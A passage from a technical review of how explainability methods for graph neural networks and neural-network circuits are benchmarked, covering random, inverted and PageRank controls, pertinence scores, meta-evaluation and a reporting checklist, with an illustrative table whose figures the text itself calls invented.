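| Greater-Than, 235 edges | 99.7% | 95.8% (30) | 99.7% (30) | 98.7% (30) | 99.8% (30) |
| InterpBench model 113, 587 edges | 99.9% | 59.1% (30) | 100.0% (30) | 97.8% (30) | 97.5% (30) |

On all three tasks, no method found the same circuit twice, though different circuits may still share most of their edges. The last row is a problem for anyone who wants a single correct list of edges. Researchers trained that model to follow one program, yet EAP-IG found 30 different sets of 587 edges that reproduced practically all its answers. Most likely, these sets are different ways of isolating one mechanism, and each can include edges that hardly matter.

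Even when the mechanism is known, more than one list of edges can describe it. InterpBench describes model 113's circuit with 30 edges but tests it by keeping whole components and all their outputs. Geng and colleagues needed 587 edges to reproduce that computation edge by edge. A search that returned exactly those 587 edges would have a precision of about 5% against the shorter list and 100% against the longer one.

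Suppose two of the 587-edge circuits share 500 edges. Grading one against the other gives a precision of 0.85 and a Jaccard index of 0.74, although both reproduce the model's answers. So a score of 0.85 against one reference isn't evidence that a search method has made mistakes. GraphXAI's best-match score would solve this if someone could list every valid circuit, but a network with thousands of edges could have too many to list.

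A more practical option is to label an edge as required only if nearly every good circuit contains it, and to leave the edges that vary out of the score. This would stop penalising harmless differences, but it fails on an example that Wang and colleagues use to explain completeness, in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. As in the A-or-B model, neither circuit is necessary, so the list of required edges is empty. The right explanation is "either of these circuits", which a label on each edge can't express.

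## Checking and reporting a benchmark result

An AUC of 0.95 is hard to interpret by itself, because the explainer may have found what the network uses, or it may only mark whatever lies nearest on a benchmark where that is enough to score well. The easiest way to find out is to run some bad explanations, which researchers call control explanations, through the same scoring code.

### Random, inverted and model-blind explanations

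A random control gives every candidate edge a random score. An inverted control reverses a real explainer's ranking. A model-blind control ranks edges by a property of the graph, such as distance from the target node, without running the model. Each control should draw from the same candidate edges as the explanations it is compared with. It should also contain the same number of edges, because larger explanations tend to do better on removal tests.

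A random baseline sometimes needs to match an explanation's shape as well as its size. In Song and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, removing one solid rectangle did far more damage than removing the same number of scattered pixels. If an explainer always returns a connected piece of the graph, its scores should also be compared with those of random connected pieces.

Luck matters more than people expect for single explanations. With $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled edges, the AUC of a random ranking has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

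$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

If six of a graph's 100 edges are labelled, the AUC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.12, so about one random ranking in 20 scores above 0.70. The mean AUC over 100 such graphs has a standard deviation of only 0.012, so a mean of 0.70 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If random edges score higher than an explainer's output, the explainer may be bad, or the test may favour scattered damage to the graph. For example, removing any edge from a small ring destroys the ring. Scoring the correct explanation of a model with a known rule helps to tell these two problems apart. If random edges also score higher than the correct explanation, the test is at fault.

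Inverting the ranking as a control adds nothing for AUC, because an AUC of 0.95 always becomes 0.05. In removal tests, the inverted ranking needs a separate run and can give new information. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) runs its tests in both orders to see whether an explainer also identifies the neighbours that don't matter. If the inverted ranking scores better than the original, it makes sense to check the sign convention in the code first, and then whether the network behaves erratically on damaged graphs. Such behaviour could explain why an inverted reference explanation scored best on one of *GInX-Eval*'s datasets.

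The most damaging result is a win for a model-blind control, because it means a good score doesn't require any information about the network.

### PageRank wins on the standard datasets

In *GraphFramEx*, Amara and colleagues included random scores, distance and personalised PageRank among the methods they tested, explaining 100 nodes with five random seeds. PageRank matched the labels best on the standard synthetic datasets.

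This is unsurprising given the structure of BA-Shapes, because PageRank's random walk keeps restarting at the target node. Apart from the few random noise edges, each house connects to the rest of the graph by one link, at a middle node with four links in total. A walker inside the house can leave only from that node, with a one-in-four chance at each visit, so it spends much of its time in the house. The same is probably true of any motif attached to a large graph by a single link.

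PageRank's win doesn't prove that the real explainers were wrong about their networks, since some networks may have ignored part of the motif.

For real graphs without labels, Amara and colleagues combine the two fidelities into a characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fid}^-}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ set how much necessity and sufficiency count. Because the score is a harmonic mean, it stays low if either part is low. With equal weights, an explanation with a $\text{Fid}^+$ of 0.05 and a $\text{Fid}^-$ of 0.05 scores 0.095, while an ordinary average of $\text{Fid}^+$ (0.05) and $1 - \text{Fid}^-$ (0.95) would give 0.5.

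For the network that uses six of 18 edges, the top two edges score 0.22, the top four 0.70 and the top six 0.94. Marking all 18 also scores 0.94, so explanations still need to be compared at equal sizes when using the formula. The formula also requires both parts to be between 0 and 1, but fidelities based on probabilities can fall outside that range.

When $1-\text{Fid}^-$ is close to 1 for every method, the equal-weight score is close to $2\,\text{Fid}^+/(1+\text{Fid}^+)$, which ranks the methods by necessity alone.

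Plain gradients, often called saliency, ranked first on the real graphs. PageRank may have lost its lead because it doesn't use node features, such as the words in a paper, which are usually informative in real graphs. The ranking on graphs with planted houses poorly predicted the ranking on real data.

*XGRAG* (2026), which explains answers that a language model bases on a graph of facts, measures how well its importance scores correlate with PageRank and treats the correlation as validation. Well-connected facts may well matter more to the answer. But PageRank scores would get a perfect result on this test even though they are computed without using the language model.

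### Controls for one ingredient

A control can also test whether an explainer's performance depends on the part credited with it. Integrated Gradients usually follows a straight line from a black image to the real one. Newer versions use an image generator to find a noise image for each photograph and a curved path from the noise to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, replaced these parts one at a time on three datasets, with two networks and two generators.

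They first straightened the paths, which did not consistently worsen the results. Then they shuffled the starting images, so that each photograph was paired with one made for a different photograph. This improved the results of removing the top-ranked pixels in all 12 combinations. Finally, they dropped the generator and started from random noise. Noise was significantly better than the full generated paths in 63 of 96 statistical comparisons and worse in five. The earlier gains over a black image seem to have come from starting with noise, which takes almost no computation to produce.

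### When good scores disagree

Explainers often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between these explanations was below 0.5. The scores also conflict, which makes it harder to choose an explainer.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on ten graph tasks, generating about two million explanations. (Nerini also led the label-propagation benchmark, but the new comparison has no reference explanations.) Its main score, pertinence, builds the random control into the measurement:

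1. Remove edges in the explainer's order, recording the output each time, until the prediction changes or 100 edges are gone.
2. Do the same number of removals in a random order.
3. Count the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further.
4. Average over many random orders.

For node features, the procedure swaps in values from a node with a different prediction. A second score counts how many changes it takes to alter the prediction, up to 100, so fewer is better. These are the results for classifying nodes, leaving out Deconvolution, whose results were close to guided backpropagation's:

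| Explainer | Edge pertinence | Feature pertinence | Edge removals needed | Feature changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 | 25.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 | 25.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 | 39.6 | 66.8 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.87 | 43.1 | 35.9 |
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 | 50.3 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 | 32.2 |
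| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 | 82.6 |

GNNExplainer is nearly as good as the leaders on features but close to random on edges, so a single score for it would be misleading. Nerini and colleagues instead look for explainers that no other explainer beats on both measures of a pair. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients consistently met this standard, though neither was best at everything. Integrated Gradients did slightly better on several measures, while gradient times input was far faster, taking 0.02 seconds per explanation against 0.73 when classifying edges.

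Pertinence counts ties as failures, so if two random orders tie at a fifth of the steps, each will on average beat the other at only 40% of them. GraphMask's 0.43 may therefore be no worse than chance, and scoring a random order in its own row would show whether that is so. A row for cutting the nearest links first would also be useful, since that order might beat a random one too. The eight methods don't include PGExplainer or SubgraphX, which failed the study's entry requirements. These included handling both features and edges and having an open-source licence.

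Other comparisons rank graph explainers differently. In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, GNNExplainer was best in every case for networks in which each node also receives its own message. *GInX-Eval* found that GNNExplainer was among the best at ordering edges and that the gradient methods did poorly. The rankings may differ partly because *GInX-Eval* fine-tunes the network each time it removes edges, while Nerini and colleagues leave it unchanged.

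Kavak and Wachinger's experiments show how much label-based and removal-based scores can disagree on images. In the table, the pointing game is the share of images whose top-ranked pixel lies inside the labelled object. Deletion tracks the class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better, and insertion tracks it as they are restored, so higher is better. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the summed importance of random sets of pixels and the drop in the model's output when those pixels are removed. The last column measures how similar the explanation of the correct class is to that of another class chosen at random, where 1 means the two maps are identical.

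| Explainer | Pointing game | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Similarity to another class's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM* | 0.909 | 0.218 | 0.214 | −0.002 | 0.860 |
| Deconvolution* | 0.785 | 0.158 | 0.117 | −0.003 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients, black start | 0.709 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Plain gradients, absolute value | 0.670 | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 | 0.562 |
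| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise starts | 0.851 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

*One of the two networks only, so comparisons with the other rows are approximate.

Guided Grad-CAM is the best at pointing to the object, but its importance scores don't correlate with what changes the output. Deconvolution produces nearly the same map for every class. It still does better than ordinary Integrated Gradients on the pointing game, presumably because outlining any object is enough to hit the labelled one.

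Deconvolution also does better on deletion, so removal tests don't detect every explainer of this kind. Different removal tests can also rank the same explainer differently. Of the 16 configurations in the full comparison, the absolute gradient ranks last on deletion and sixth on insertion.

Averaging columns that disagree would hide the disagreement. It is better to identify which column matches the intended use, and to disqualify any method that fails a basic control. The evidence for a method is stronger when it leads on several measures with different weaknesses than when it leads on only one. The version that Kavak and Wachinger propose, with 16 noise starts, ranked first on seven of their nine measures.

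### Testing the score itself

Controls test explainers while the score stays fixed, but the score itself may be flawed. Hedström and colleagues (2023) built a toolkit called MetaQuantus to evaluate scores, which they call meta-evaluation. It tests whether a score stays the same after harmless changes and gets worse after damaging ones, as any good score should.

The toolkit scores several explainers, disturbs the input or the network's weights, and then recomputes the explanations and scores. After a slight disturbance, each explainer's scores should have a similar distribution to before, and the explainers should keep their ranking. After a severe disturbance, the scores should be clearly different and worse. Each comparison gives a number between 0 and 1, and the average of these numbers is the scoring method's grade.

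Slight noise is easy to define for a photograph but harder to define for a graph, because an edge is either present or absent, and deleting one can turn a house-shaped graph into a ring. Some changes to graphs are certainly harmless, though. Neither renumbering the nodes nor the kind of rescaling that improved Deconvolution's results in the label-propagation benchmark should ever affect a score.

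Undoing a network's training alters it drastically, but AUC on BA-Shapes would probably change little, judging by the high scores Wang and colleagues recorded for barely trained networks.

A failure like this could come from the explainer, the score, or both. If the explainer returns the same mask for both networks, a score that only compares masks with labels will also be the same for both. Damaging the explanations directly tests the score alone, and *F-Fidelity* tests its own score this way.

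Passing these checks is a minimum requirement. A removal score could stay steady under noise and fall when someone scrambles the network's weights, yet still be distorted by the network's tendency to classify every damaged brain scan as healthy.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a benchmark result:

1. The definition of importance, since explainers that correctly compute different definitions can get very different scores. Sarpong and Commey want studies to state the assumptions behind an attribution, and for a removal test these include how it removes an edge.
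2. The source of the labels and the exact version of the dataset, with its number of nodes and edges. A name such as MUTAG or BA-Shapes isn't enough to identify the data.
3. Evidence that the network uses the labelled parts. This should include the effect of removing the reference explanation, and a search for simpler rules such as the average degree in BA-2Motifs.
4. The candidate pool, because distant edges that can't affect the prediction inflate the AUC.
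5. The cut-off, how the researchers chose it, and the best score anyone could get with it. A low ceiling can make a good explainer look bad.
6. The controls, in the same table as the explainers and at the same size. For graphs these should include random edges, random connected pieces, distance and PageRank. Circuits need random circuits of equal size.
7. Results for several networks, from different seeds and preferably different designs. Of the 19 earlier works that Proszewska and Siddharth list, five compare explanations across models and two test whether explanations stay consistent. They warn that changes in raw output aren't comparable between models with different output scales, so each network needs its own controls.
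8. The spread across individual explanations. A mean of 0.80 could come from explanations that all score about 0.80, or from perfect ones four times in five and worthless ones otherwise. Someone relying on one explanation needs to know which. Nerini and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 explanations for a first assessment and at least 200 before using an explainer in production.

The last two items are easy to confuse. Scoring a hundred explanations from one trained network measures how the score varies between nodes, but not how it varies between training runs.

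### Reading a results table

Suppose a paper introduces Explainer P and reports an AUC of 0.95 on planted houses, compared with 0.88 for an older Explainer Q. The invented figures below are averages over five networks trained from different seeds, with 100 nodes explained in each. $\text{Fid}^+$ is the drop in probability after removing six edges, and the last column gives its lowest and highest average among the five networks.

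| Explanation | AUC | AUC with scrambled weights | $\text{Fid}^+$ | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer P | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.27–0.36 |
| Explainer Q | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.18–0.65 |
| Personalised PageRank | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.29–0.37 |
| Random connected piece | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.26–0.34 |
| Random edges | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| P reversed | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
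| Reference explanation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.21–0.67 |

Explainer P has the higher AUC of the two, but scrambling the network's weights lowers its AUC by only 0.01, so P finds the house almost as well when the network has learned nothing.

Explainer Q's score drops almost to chance when the weights are scrambled, so its success depends on what the network learned. Removing Q's six edges also does much more damage than removing P's.

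PageRank slightly outscores P in every column without using the network. P's $\text{Fid}^+$ isn't impressive either, since cutting a random connected piece of six edges around the node has almost the same effect.

P easily beats random edges, but so would nearly any method that favours edges close to the node, because most edges in the neighbourhood are far from it. P also passes the reversed-ranking control, since removing the edges it ranks lowest doesn't change the prediction, but PageRank would pass too. If the paper had included only these two controls, P would have looked like a clear success.

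The last row supports the labels for most of the networks, because removing the house lowers the probability by 0.55 on average. In one network, however, the drop is only 0.21, which is smaller than the drop for P, PageRank or even a random connected piece. That network may be counting the links around each node, in which case the house is the wrong reference explanation for it. Q also has its lowest $\text{Fid}^+$, 0.18, on this network.

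The paper could fairly report that Q beat the controls on four of the five networks and lost to a random connected piece on the fifth. It has almost no evidence that P's explanations depend on the network.
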